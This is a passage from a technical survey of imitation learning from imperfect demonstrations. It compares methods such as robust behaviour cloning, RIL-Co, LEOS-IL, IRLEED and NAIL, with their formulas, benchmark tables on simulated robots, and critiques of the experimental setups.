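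It also works for continuous actions, which can't be counted like discrete ones. In the earlier steering example, 85% of the recorded angles were 0.2 and 15% were 1, so minimising squared error gave their average, 0.32. If the first clone is a normal distribution with the data's mean and variance, the angle 0.2 gets about 16 times the weight of the angle 1. Training again with these weights lowers the average to 0.21.

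If the wrong action is more common, the same process strengthens it. In the state where the bad policy supplied 56% of the decisions, the share of good actions falls from 44% to 38% in the second round and 23% in the fifth. Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge that the method then fits the bad behaviour. Liu and colleagues add that an early clone may give a low weight to a good and informative pair only because it hasn't learned that pair yet. RBC did better than Noisy BC in their own tests with recording errors, including on small datasets.

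Sasaki and Yamashina tested execution errors on simulated robots. At each step, the demonstrator took a wrong action with a set probability and then had to continue from wherever it ended up. The hardest dataset combined recordings with error probabilities from 5% to 100%, averaging about 52%. The table scales returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the faultless expert scores 1.

| | Noisy BC | GAIL | DRIL |
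|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.06 | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

Noisy BC used neither a simulator nor quality labels. GAIL and DRIL (disagreement-regularised imitation learning) used a simulator but were not designed for bad demonstrations. GAIL did hardly better than acting at random. DRIL trains several clones and uses their disagreement to judge whether the learner has left the demonstrated states. It did about as well as Noisy BC on Ant and somewhat worse on Hopper, but failed on HalfCheetah. The average error rate of 52% did less harm than it might have because the wrong actions were uniformly random. They were spread over the whole range while the right ones clustered, so the cluster was still the most common choice. When the wrong action was always zero, Noisy BC did worse.

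Some of the improvement came from averaging several clones rather than from reweighting. The method trains five clones on separate parts of the data in each of five rounds and averages them, which takes about 25 times as much computation as BC. In a separate test with 50,000 pairs, a single clone averaged 0.20 over four robots, an ensemble of five ordinary clones 0.44, and the full method 0.75, so using an ensemble accounted for nearly half the gain. On Walker2d the full method reached only 0.36.

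### Judging whole demonstrations by their entropy

If whole runs are bad, it makes sense to give each run one weight. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, by Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), does this by looking for the runs that agree best with one another. For any choice of weights, the method fits the most random policy that matches the weighted average features of the data. It then chooses the weights that make this policy the least random. Each weight can be at most 1, and the weights must add up to M, the number of runs the user is prepared to trust.

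Suppose three drivers reach the edge of the lane, where two steer and one holds course, and the method keeps M = 2 of them. Keeping the two who steer gives a policy with no randomness at the edge, while keeping one of each gives a policy that takes each action with probability one half. The method prefers the less random policy, so it gives the driver who holds course a weight of zero. If two of the three had held course, it would have discarded the one who steered.

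Hussein and colleagues tested the method on a 5×5 grid, first with two correct demonstrations and one adversarial one, then with two correct and three random ones. Both times, it gave every bad demonstration zero weight. It can reject a random majority because random demonstrations disagree with each other as well as with the correct ones. The resulting policies were right in 83% and 92% of cases, compared with 100% for two correct demonstrations alone. The correct demonstrations differed between these tests, which may explain the gap.

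The method was also tested on Mountain Car and Acrobot, two small control tasks, with adversarial runs in which the expert's recorded actions were replaced with the opposite ones, a recording error that affects the whole run. The method kept its performance as long as the bad runs were in the minority, while BC and two IRL methods declined. The IRL methods did worse even though they used 1.5 million simulated steps. Once the bad runs outnumbered the good ones, every method performed close to random.

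The method needs M in advance, and inspecting sampled runs can supply it. It also needs the good and bad runs to conflict in the same situations. If a run goes neatly to the wrong destination and shares few states with the others, it adds little entropy and can keep its weight. ILEED, an offline method that estimates each demonstrator's skill, has a related weakness. As Pan and colleagues point out, it models poor behaviour as choosing actions uniformly at random.

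### Comparing runs with a clean reference set

A learner can use a few runs that someone has checked to recognise bad runs, even consistent ones. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, train a classifier to tell checked runs from those in the main dataset. They weight each run by d/(1 − d), limited to between 0.001 and 2, where d is the classifier's probability that the run came from the checked set. They then apply ordinary BC with these weights.

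With a perfect classifier, d/(1 − d) equals how common a run is among the clean data divided by how common it is in the whole dataset. If 30% of the runs are bad and look nothing like the clean ones, every clean run gets a weight of 1/0.7, or 1.43, and every bad run gets the minimum weight.

Pandian and Baheri say their guarantee does not depend on δ, the share of bad runs, but this is true only if the upper limit on the weights is at least 1/(1 − δ). Their limit of 2 covers shares up to 50%. A share of 80% would need a limit of 5, which would raise the factor that multiplies the classifier's errors in the bound from 9 to 36. The limit may do less harm in practice than in theory, because if it reduces the weight of every clean run equally, the clean runs still dominate and the best policy hardly changes.

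In tests on four simulated robots with bad shares from 20% to 100% of the trajectories, the weighted clone kept over 80% of its clean performance up to a bad share of 60%. Plain BC kept roughly 1 − 0.8δ, or 52% at the same point. Two things make these results difficult to interpret:

- **The reference set was large.** It contained 20% of the expert trajectories, and the comparison did not include a clone trained on those trajectories alone. Someone who has that many verified runs should try this first.
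- **The results with 100% bad data are surprisingly good.** With every training run's actions corrupted, the weighted clone still scored over 10,000 on HalfCheetah, compared with about 2,500 for plain BC. The reference runs only set the weights, so both clones learned from the same corrupted actions. Reweighting has no clean runs to favour in that case, and the paper's explanation, that the classifier identifies corrupted runs, doesn't account for the difference.

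The reference set must also include every good way of doing the task. If all the checked drivers pass an obstacle on the left, those who pass it equally well on the right will look suspicious.

### Learning only part of a bad demonstration

Reducing the weight of a bad run also discards whatever it did well. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* tries to repair the data instead. It marks the half of the states and the half of the actions that look least like their neighbours. Models trained on the rest then reconstruct each marked state from its action, or each marked action from its state. If only 10% of the actions are bad, at least four fifths of the marked actions were fine. The method suits sensor noise, which affects states and actions independently, better than it suits demonstrations from an operator who did the job badly.

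*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) keeps the bad actions unchanged but uses them for only part of the training. The method builds on Diffusion Policy, which learns to turn random noise into a sequence of actions by removing the noise in stages. At high noise levels, the network can determine only the broad plan, such as which way to go round a wall. At low noise levels, it refines details such as the grip. The method can therefore train on jerky demonstrations with a sensible plan at high noise levels, and on skilled demonstrations with the wrong goal at low ones. It uses good demonstrations at every level.

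One way to set the cutoff for jerky runs is to add increasing noise to the actions until a classifier can no longer tell good from bad. Trying several cutoffs takes more work but sometimes gives better results.

In one experiment, a point had to move through a maze, and the data had 50 smooth runs and 5,000 jerky ones. In another, a robot had to sort red and blue blocks into two bins, and the data had 50 correct demonstrations and 200 that put each colour in the wrong bin.

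| Success rate | Bad share of runs | Good runs only | All runs, with tuned weights | Ambient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 99% | 57.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Block sorting | 80% | 61.0% | 22.7% | 93.3% |

In the maze, ordinary training on all the runs was equally successful, but its paths were twice as jerky. The sorting result is more striking because most of the demonstrations were bad in a consistent way, which would make both Noisy BC and the entropy method fail. Trained on the good runs alone, the robot placed only 62% of the blocks, though it chose the right bin for 98.6% of those it placed. When the reversed demonstrations were included, it learned to grasp from them and placed 95% of the blocks, while still choosing the right bin 98.2% of the time.

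This was possible because Wei and colleagues specified which demonstrations were good. A user has to do the same, so the method doesn't help find the bad runs. It also doesn't yet handle differences in what the robot observes. But if an inspection has already identified 50 good runs, the results suggest the remaining runs are worth keeping.

### States that the data do not cover

None of these methods can teach the clone what to do in a state where no demonstrator acted well. In the lane example, RBC and Noisy BC would still learn to hold when on the verge, while a method that removes the bad driver's runs would have no data for the verge. That clone would behave like one trained on a smaller clean dataset, and its mistakes would tend to compound in the same way. The problem is worse in long tasks where the demonstrator can slip at any step and rarely recovers, because the number of demonstrations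 an offline learner needs can then grow exponentially with the horizon. With a simulator, the learner could find the way back from the verge to the edge, but it would still need some way to tell that it should be at the edge.

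## Using a simulator to separate good demonstrations from bad

Even with a simulator, the learner needs some indication of which data is good. IRL methods for mixed data either assume that most of the data is good or use a person's scores for some of the state-action pairs, rankings of whole runs, or the demonstrators' identities.

All of these methods assume that the log stores the states correctly. *DIDA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) argues that GAIL can handle distorted states only when the distortion is small Gaussian noise.

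### A majority of good data

Tangkaratt and colleagues propose RIL-Co (robust imitation learning with co-pseudo-labelling), which needs no labels. It requires only that more than half of the recorded pairs come from the good policy.

In the lane example, suppose 30% of the data come from the driver who always holds. This driver holds at the edge in 12% of decisions, so "edge, hold" makes up 3.6% of the demonstrations. GAIL's classifier compares the demonstrations with the learner's own runs. Once the learner stops holding at the edge, the pair appears only in the demonstrations, so the classifier labels it as a demonstration and the learner is rewarded for holding there again.

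RIL-Co compares the demonstrations with a set that is half learner's runs and half bad demonstrations. The pair "edge, hold" makes up at least 6% of this comparison set, whatever the learner does, so it is more common there than in the demonstrations, and the classifier labels it as bad. If 60% of the demonstrations were bad, the pair would make up 7.2% of all demonstrations, and the classifier would label it as good.

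The general argument uses a classifier with a score g(s,a), which should be positive for good pairs and negative for bad ones. With a loss function ℓ, the classifier minimises

$$R(g) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\ell(g)] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{comparison}}[\ell(-g)]$$

The loss must be *symmetric*, meaning that ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) equals the same constant c for every score g. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^g), is symmetric with c = 1. For a score of 2, for example, the two losses are 0.12 and 0.88. The logistic loss in GAIL is not symmetric, since its two values add up to 1.39 for a score of 0 and 2.25 for a score of 2.

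Let δ be the bad share of the data, and suppose that the learner's behaviour is a mixture of the good policy, with share κ, and the bad policy. The comparison set then contains good behaviour with share κ/2, and

$$2R(g) = (1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(g)] + \delta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell(g)] + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(-g)] + \big(1-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell(-g)]$$

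Symmetry lets us replace ℓ(g) by c − ℓ(−g) in the second term and ℓ(−g) by c − ℓ(g) in the third. Collecting terms gives the lemma behind RIL-Co:

$$R(g) = \Big(1-\delta-\frac{\kappa}{2}\Big)\cdot\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(g)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell(-g)]\Big) + \text{constant}$$

The expression after the dot is the loss of a classifier trained on perfectly sorted good and bad data. If the factor in front is positive, the same classifier minimises both sides, so training on the mixed sets separates good from bad. Since κ can't exceed 1, the factor is always positive when less than half the data is bad. But it can still be small. With 43% bad data and a learner that already behaves perfectly, it is only 0.07, so sampling errors in a finite dataset matter more.

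A logistic classifier's scores would move closer to zero as the two sets grew more alike. With 30% bad data and a perfect learner, its best score would be 0.34 for a pair that only the good policy produces and −0.51 for one that only the bad policy produces. With a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid, the best scores are as far from zero as the classifier can make them.

### Two classifiers and their labels

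Nobody has sorted out the bad demonstrations for the comparison set, so RIL-Co has to guess them. It trains two classifiers for this purpose:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves, one for each classifier.
2. Run the current policy in the simulator for 640 steps.
3. Let each classifier score 640 pairs from its own half and pass up to 128 of those it considers most clearly bad to the other classifier.
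4. Update each classifier on its own half of the demonstrations, the bad examples it received and the learner's runs.
5. Train the policy with the reward ℓ(−g), which is high where the score is high, and return to step 2.

A single classifier that labels its own training data tends to become more confident in its early mistakes. Training two classifiers on each other's labels reduces this problem because they learn from different demonstrations.

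The limit of 128 pairs suits datasets with many bad pairs better than those with few. If 9% of the data are bad, 640 pairs include about 58 bad ones, so a classifier that labels 128 as bad must be wrong about more than half of them. With clean data, all these labels are wrong. Tangkaratt and colleagues found that GAIL tended to do better than RIL-Co on clean data, and they suspect that the labels introduce a bias. They suggest starting with ordinary GAIL and gradually introducing the labels.

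### The learner is not always a mixture

The lemma assumes that the learner always behaves like a mixture of the good and bad policies. Tangkaratt and colleagues justify this by arguing that the learner resembles the bad policy before training and gradually becomes more like the good one. In the lane example, however, an untrained policy may steer while in the centre, which neither driver does.

This violation does no harm. "Centre, steer" appears only in the comparison set, so the classifier labels it as bad and the learner stops doing it.

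A learner that overuses good behaviour is a bigger problem. Suppose skilled operators of a delivery robot regularly stop to charge it, while unskilled ones let the battery run flat. Waiting at the charger then counts as good behaviour, so a learner that only waits there earns the highest possible reward from a fixed classifier and never delivers anything. The proof that RIL-Co recovers the good policy rules this learner out only by assuming that the learner's behaviour is a mixture of the skilled and unskilled operators' behaviour.

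In practice, the classifier keeps learning from the learner's latest runs, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. If 30% of the data are bad and only skilled operators charge, the pair appears 0.7 times as often in the demonstrations as in the skilled operators' runs, and half as often in the comparison set as in the learner's runs. The classifier therefore labels waiting as bad only when the learner waits more than 1.4 times as often as a skilled operator.

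### How well RIL-Co worked

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested RIL-Co on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. For each robot, they trained a policy on the true reward and saved six snapshots during training. The best snapshot supplied 10,000 good pairs for every dataset, and the other five supplied up to 7,500 bad ones. On Ant, the best snapshot scored 3,500 and the others between 0 and 1,400.

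The datasets are labelled with noise rates from 0 to 0.4, but the actual shares of bad pairs are 0%, 9%, 20%, 33% and 43%. Every dataset has the same number of good pairs, so a lower return can't be due to having fewer of them.

The methods that used a simulator each ran for 20 million steps, and every test was repeated five times. When up to 9% of the demonstrations were bad, RIL-Co did about as well as the best of the other methods. From 20% upwards it did best, while BC and the GAIL variants got worse as the share of bad demonstrations grew. GAIL with a symmetric loss but no bad examples was less robust than RIL-Co, and so were versions of RIL-Co with the logistic loss or a single classifier.

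The setup favoured RIL-Co in two ways. First, the bad demonstrations came from earlier stages of the same reinforcement learning algorithm that trained the learner, so the learner probably passed through similar behaviour. People who do a task badly may not behave like a half-trained network. Second, the comparison included no robust form of BC, only a baseline that minimised squared error, which averages good and bad actions. The experiment therefore shows that RIL-Co improves on GAIL, but not that separating the data requires a simulator.

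### Scores for individual pairs

If someone can judge the data, a good majority is no longer necessary. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, ask a person to give some of the pairs a confidence score r(s,a), the probability that the pair came from the best policy. The scorer, like someone who ranks runs, needn't be able to do the task. Bayes' rule then gives the occupancy measure of the good policy:

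$$\rho_{\text{good}}(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)\,\rho_{\text{data}}(s,a)}{1-\delta}$$

In the lane example with 30% bad data, "edge, steer" has a score of 1 and a weight of 1/0.7 = 1.43. Because both drivers do "centre, hold", it has a score of 0.72 and a weight of 1.02. "Edge, hold" has a weight of zero. The average score over the dataset is an estimate of the share of good data, 1 − δ.

Wu and colleagues use the scores in two methods. 2IWIL predicts the missing scores with a classifier and then runs GAIL on the weighted data. IC-GAIL mixes the learner's runs with an estimate of the bad behaviour and trains the learner until this mixture matches the whole dataset. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but performed better in the end.

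The weights don't depend on a simulator, so BC could use them equally well. The simulator helps after the weighting, when the learner has to act in states that the good demonstrations don't cover.

Reliable scores can be hard to get, even for researchers. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had no confidence scores for its comparison with 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, so it used the demonstrator's normalised true reward, which someone with only recordings doesn't have. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) avoids manual scores by adjusting the weights until the resulting policy does well on a separate loss. The information about quality must then come from whatever that loss measures.

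### Rankings of whole runs

Judging which of two runs is better is often easier than giving either one a probability. T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation) learns a reward under which the better run in each comparison has the higher total, and then trains a policy on that reward. The policy can be better than any of the demonstrations. For example, if people rank runs with three deliveries above runs with two, and those above runs with one, the learned reward may increase with each delivery. A policy that maximises this reward in a simulator might then make five deliveries.

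D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation) uses the simulator to generate the rankings automatically. It trains a clone, runs it with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions, and ranks the noisier runs lower, on the assumption that noise makes the clone worse. Pan and colleagues point out that in complex tasks performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. The method also can't correct a wrong goal that the demonstrations share. If the clone has learned to put parts on the wrong tray, noise makes it miss that tray more often, and the learned reward favours the wrong tray even more strongly. Human rankings would correct this, because the person knows which tray is right.

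A learner that outscores its demonstrator has not necessarily inferred the demonstrator's goal. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined imitation with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their learner averaged 5.33 times the demonstrator's score over six Atari games. They attribute this partly to the games, which tend to reward novelty.

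### Names of the demonstrators

VILD, the method in *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*, uses the demonstrators' names to estimate how much Gaussian noise each person adds to the right action, and gives more influence to those who add less. On the snapshot data, VILD did badly even when only 9% of the demonstrations were bad. Tangkaratt and colleagues suggest that this is because a bad policy can be very consistent, for example by always outputting the same action. When they instead made bad demonstrations by adding Gaussian noise to the good actions, VILD did well, and RIL-Co matched it after 20 million steps.

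*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* allows for consistent faults too. Its method, IRLEED, models demonstrator i as

$$\pi_i(a\mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\,Q_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big)$$

where θ describes the reward that everyone shares, ε_i is the demonstrator's own bias, and Q is the long-run value of an action under the biased reward. The precision β_i says how reliably the demonstrator picks valuable actions. A tired driver has a low precision, while a driver who likes to be near the edge has a bias.

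IRLEED estimates the shared reward together with each demonstrator's bias and precision, and more precise demonstrators have more influence on the reward. It penalises large biases, because otherwise it could fit each demonstrator's behaviour with a separate bias and learn no shared reward. This works if demonstrators have different biases, but if they all consistently make the same mistake, the method will treat it as part of the shared reward.

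IRLEED also has an offline version, so the experiments test fairly directly what the simulator adds. They used three simulated demonstrators per dataset and 30 repetitions. The table gives the average return relative to the best demonstrator. Plain IRL here means inverse soft-Q learning, which represents the reward and the policy with one function. ILEED is the related method based on BC.

| Demonstrators and task | Plain IRL, simulator | Plain IRL, offline | IRLEED, simulator | IRLEED, offline | ILEED, offline |
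|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| erratic and biased, Cartpole | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.38 |
| erratic and biased, Lunar Lander | 0.68 | 0.81 | 1.28 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| consistent but biased, Cartpole | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| consistent but biased, Lunar Lander | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 0.85 |

Modelling the demonstrators improved the result in every row, but the simulator clearly helped IRLEED only in the last one. These are small tasks, and the demonstrators behaved essentially as the method assumes. On Hopper, with one run each from a good, a mediocre and a poor policy, IRLEED did better than plain IRL but worse than training on the good run alone.

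### LEOS-IL

LEOS-IL, the method of Pan and colleagues, also uses names but makes no assumption about what bad behaviour looks like. It relies on the mixture model introduced earlier, in which the demonstrators differ only in skill.

First, a classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each pair. Let f be the probability that a pair is good when good and bad pairs are equally common, α_i the skill of demonstrator i, and n_i the number of pairs that this demonstrator recorded. Then

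$$P(i\mid s,a) = \frac{n_i\,[\alpha_i f + (1-\alpha_i)(1-f)]}{\sum_j n_j\,[\alpha_j f + (1-\alpha_j)(1-f)]}$$

In the earlier example with Ann and Ben, the classifier would predict Ann with probability 67% for a pair on the way to A and 25% for one on the way to B. If A is the right destination, these predictions correspond to f = 1 and f = 0, and a prediction of 50% corresponds to f = 0.5. The formula can therefore turn a prediction of who gave the demonstration into a quality score. If the demonstrators were equally skilled, the prediction would be the same for every pair.

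The skills are unknown at the start, so LEOS-IL guesses them at random and fits f. It then sets each demonstrator's skill to the share of their pairs with f above 0.5 and repeats the process. If the estimated skills end up almost identical, it starts again with new guesses. Finally, an expert checks five pairs to make sure the labels aren't the wrong way round. This whole stage is offline.

In the second stage, the learner practises in the simulator with the reward −log(1 − f). In each of 200 rounds, LEOS-IL does the following:

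1. It runs the current policy and lowers the scores of pairs that look like the learner's.
2. It continues to train the scores to predict the demonstrators, and smooths them between good demonstrations and the learner's runs.
3. It labels the highest-scoring share k of the demonstrations as good.
4. It trains the policy further on the updated reward.

The early runs help because the untrained learner provides examples of behaviour that are almost certainly bad, and bad demonstrations that resemble them lose their high scores. Once the learner has improved, the same step would lower the scores of good behaviour. LEOS-IL therefore stops relabelling when the labels hardly change. Without this stopping rule, the return on Ant fell from 6,085 to 2,130 with 50% bad data and from 5,932 to 1,018 with 90%.

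Pan and colleagues acknowledge that maximising this reward could favour a learner that repeats a few high-scoring pairs, like the robot that never leaves its charger. Their proof that LEOS-IL recovers the good policy assumes this doesn't happen. The proof also assumes that every policy the learner could follow stays within the demonstrated state-action pairs, which is unlikely for a robot that can fall over in many ways.

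### BC, GAIL, RIL and LEOS-IL on the same data

Pan and colleagues built datasets from six simulated demonstrators with 5,000 pairs each. Each demonstrator combined pairs from the same fully trained policy and the same early snapshot. Their skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test, which made half of the data bad, and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other, which made 90% bad. The table gives average returns over five repetitions. RIL is the majority-based method described above.

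| Task and bad share of pairs | Dataset mean | BC | GAIL | RIL | LEOS-IL | GAIL on good data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 50% | 4,016 | 1,342 | 1,387 | 102 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah, 50% | 9,989 | 2,318 | 3,036 | 1,632 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer, 50% | 191 | 21 | 77 | 29 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d, 50% | 3,097 | 308 | 949 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant, 90% | 1,816 | 1,473 | 1,440 | 2 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
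| HalfCheetah, 90% | 5,222 | 3,754 | 3,163 | 964 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer, 90% | 71 | 28 | 37 | 45 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d, 90% | 1,063 | 437 | 738 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

A simulator alone did little to improve plain imitation. On Ant, GAIL and BC performed about equally well at both proportions of bad data. On HalfCheetah with 90% bad data, BC had the higher average, but GAIL's results varied so much that it is uncertain which method was better. GAIL did better than BC on Swimmer and Walker2d, but its returns were still far below LEOS-IL's.

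RIL assumes that most demonstrations are good, which was not true in either test, so its poor results are weak evidence of how it performs when that assumption holds. In the lemma, when 50% of the demonstrations are bad, the factor 1 − δ − κ/2 shrinks to zero as the learner approaches the good policy. When 90% are bad, the factor turns negative once more than a fifth of the learner's behaviour is good, and the ideal classifier then ranks the bad policy above the good one.

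In all eight tests, LEOS-IL had the highest average of the methods given the mixed data. However, it still scored below the dataset mean on HalfCheetah with 50% bad data.

### Why plain imitation fell below the dataset mean

A policy that matched the data perfectly would earn the dataset mean, but BC and GAIL scored below it in every row. Part of GAIL's gap is unrelated to the bad data, since even with good data only, it reached between 58% and 86% of the trained policy's return on the four tasks. But if it had reached the same percentages of the dataset mean with 50% bad data, its returns would have been roughly twice what they were, so the mixture must have caused additional harm.

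The most likely reason is that the learners blended two incompatible ways of moving. A policy that outputs one average action with some random variation can't represent two different gaits, and an action halfway between them may make the robot stumble. The bad policy itself earned 4,030 on HalfCheetah, more than BC or GAIL achieved with either dataset. BC also did better with 90% bad data than with 50% on all four tasks, which is consistent with a nearly uniform dataset being easier to copy than an even mixture.

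The results also depend on when training stops. The table averages the last five saved versions of each policy. With 50% bad data on Swimmer, BC's best version earned 329, compared with 21 for its last five and 305 for LEOS-IL. But identifying that version requires the true reward, which a learner from demonstrations doesn't have. Stopping time also doesn't explain the whole gap, since even the best BC versions on Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d remained below the dataset mean with 50% bad data.

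### What the simulator added to the labels

With 50% bad data, the offline stage of LEOS-IL already labelled at least 99.9% of the pairs correctly, so the simulator wasn't needed to separate good from bad. The six demonstrators differed so much in skill that a good pair was nine times as likely to come from the best as from the worst, and the reverse was true of bad pairs.

With 90% bad data, the demonstrators were closer in skill. A bad pair came from the best demonstrator with probability 16% and from the worst with probability 18%, so it was harder to judge a pair's quality from who demonstrated it. On Ant, only 52% of the pairs that the offline stage labelled as good were good. After refinement with the learner's runs, this rose to 98%. Without the relabelling step, the return was 3,316 instead of 5,932.

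These figures probably overstate how much the simulator helped. Pan and colleagues set k to the true share of good pairs, 10%, which nobody would know exactly in practice. The offline stage had labelled about 5,900 pairs as good, while the refined version had to choose exactly 3,000, the correct number. Taking the 3,000 pairs with the best offline scores might have removed many of the errors without a simulator, but Pan and colleagues do not report this comparison. The starting precision of 52% was also unusually low. In four other Ant experiments, which differed in how many pairs the expert checked, the starting precision was between 75% and 80%.

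Setting k too high hurts the method much more than setting it too low. On Ant with 90% bad data, it scored 5,888 with k at 5%, 5,932 at 10%, 3,663 at 15% and 1,757 at 20%. If 10 out of 100 inspected runs are good, the Wilson interval for the share of good runs is about 6% to 17%, and a k near the lower end is safer.

The benchmark also lacks a clone trained only on the pairs that LEOS-IL selected. Such a clone would show how much of the final return came from sorting the data and how much from practising in the simulator. Anyone who has the demonstrators' names can make this comparison, because the sorting stage and the clone both work offline.

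## Mistakes at every step of a long task

Choosing the most frequent recorded action corrects random lapses only if the recordings cover every step. When the demonstrator actually steps aside 10% of the time, only 14% of recordings reach the last step of the 20-step path. On a 100-step path, about one in 34,000 would. Sorting good demonstrations from bad doesn't help with steps that hardly any recording reaches.

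Sriraman and colleagues work out how many recordings a learner needs from their noisy expert, who follows a good policy π* but lapses with probability η at each decision. The lapses are execution errors, and the learner has to match π* itself. We assume at first that the learner knows η and the distribution of actions during a lapse.

### How many recordings it takes

A learner that knows the noise can correct for it. For each candidate policy, it works out how likely the recordings would be if the demonstrator followed that policy with the known lapses, and it picks the likeliest candidate. Suppose π* always takes the same action in the same situation. With N recordings, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and those of π* is then at most of order

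$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\;\frac{\log|\Pi|}{N}$$

With clean demonstrations, the first factor disappears and the horizon with it. The factor therefore shows how many times more recordings the lapses make necessary:

| Lapses per step | 31 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 155 |
| 5% | 5.4 | 187 | 150 billion |
| 20% | 1,600 | 7.7 billion | 4 × 10^48 |

The factor stays below about 3 if the demonstrator averages no more than one lapse per run. With more lapses, it soon exceeds the size of any practical dataset.

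Methods in general share this weakness. Suppose the path has 31 decisions, and the last is a choice between two doors, A and B. The good policy goes forward 30 times and then always takes the same door. A demonstrator who lapses on the path steps aside, which ends the run, and one who lapses at the doors picks a door at random. If the demonstrator has a 20% chance of lapsing at each decision, only one recording in 808 reaches the doors.

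If no recording reaches the doors, the dataset is the same whether A or B is right, and the learner can only guess. To be right three times out of four whichever door is correct, it needs at least 404 recordings. With 100 decisions, it needs about two billion. Sriraman and colleagues use this construction to prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable. Their formal result for all offline methods applies only to very small target errors, but the two-door example has the same growth for a much less demanding target.

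### Why a simulator alone doesn't help

Both versions of the example have the same path and the same lapses, and differ only in which door the good policy takes. A learner with a simulator can walk to the doors and try both any number of times, but it sees no reward, and its observations don't depend on which door is right.

The same is true of the formal proof. It fixes one task and one kind of noise, and the two hypotheses differ only in the demonstrator's policy. Sriraman and colleagues state the result for offline learners, but simulator runs would look identical under both hypotheses, so the bound also applies to IRL and adversarial imitation. It holds even for a learner that knows every transition probability, because the information about the last step has to come from the demonstrator.

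### Asking the demonstrator along the learner's own runs

The remedy that Sriraman and colleagues propose is called NAIL (noise-robust aggregation for imitation learning). It needs demonstrator queries as well as somewhere to run the learner, and it resembles DAgger:

1. Give every candidate policy the same weight.
2. Run the weighted mixture of the candidates.
3. Ask the noisy demonstrator what they would do in each state of that run.
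4. For each candidate, compute the probability of these answers, allowing for lapses. Multiply the candidate's weight by the geometric mean of the probabilities.
5. Return to step 2. After n rounds, pick one round at random and keep its mixture.

The learner doesn't carry out the demonstrator's answers. If it always did, it would just be collecting ordinary demonstrations, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out. In NAIL, a lapse at step 3 spoils one answer but doesn't affect how the run continues to step 4. With querying, an execution error therefore does only as much harm as a recording error.

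Both candidates in the example go forward until they reach the doors, so the learner gets there in every round. With 20% lapses, the demonstrator names the right door 90% of the time, and the majority of three answers is right 97% of the time. It would take 808 recordings on average to capture even one choice of door.

NAIL itself is more cautious than a majority vote. Because it uses the geometric mean over 31 answers, one right answer at the doors raises the odds of the right candidate by only 7%, and reaching odds of nine to one takes about 39 rounds. This caution shows up in the guarantee. The expected squared Hellinger distance is at most of order

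$$\frac{H}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

so for a target distance ε, the number of rounds grows with H²/ε². That is polynomial in the horizon instead of exponential. In the worst case, any method that queries a noisy demonstrator needs a number of rounds that grows at least with H/ε², so NAIL is within about a factor of H of the best possible.

### When the noise is unknown

In practice, nobody knows exactly how often a demonstrator lapses or what they do when it happens. If a demonstrator goes left nine times out of ten, we can't tell from those choices whether they always mean to go left and sometimes slip, or occasionally go right on purpose.

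A second algorithm, NAILGUN, avoids this problem by assuming that the good policy always takes the same action in the same state. It also needs an upper limit α on the lapse rate and an upper limit ρ on how often a lapse produces any particular action, with α(1 + ρ) below 1. This is the earlier condition that guarantees the right answer is the most common one.

NAILGUN always takes the action with the most weight behind it. For each answer, it multiplies the weight of every candidate that agrees by √((1 − α)/(αρ)). If α is 0.2 and all lapses in a state produce the same wrong action, so that ρ is 1, each answer doubles the weight of the candidates that agree with it. The number of rounds is of order

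$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon\,(1-\alpha(1+\rho))^2}$$

which doesn't depend on the horizon.

The table compares the guarantees for a noisy demonstrator in the earlier example, which has 100 states, two actions and 2^100 possible policies. The target distance is 0.1, all constants are set to one, and ρ = 1 for NAILGUN. With the same target and constants, 690 clean demonstrations would be enough.

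| Lapses and length | Recordings only | Rounds of NAIL | Rounds of NAILGUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 100 steps | 130,000 | 77 million | 860 |
| 20%, 31 steps | 1.1 million | 10 million | 1,900 |
| 20%, 100 steps | 5 trillion | 110 million | 1,900 |

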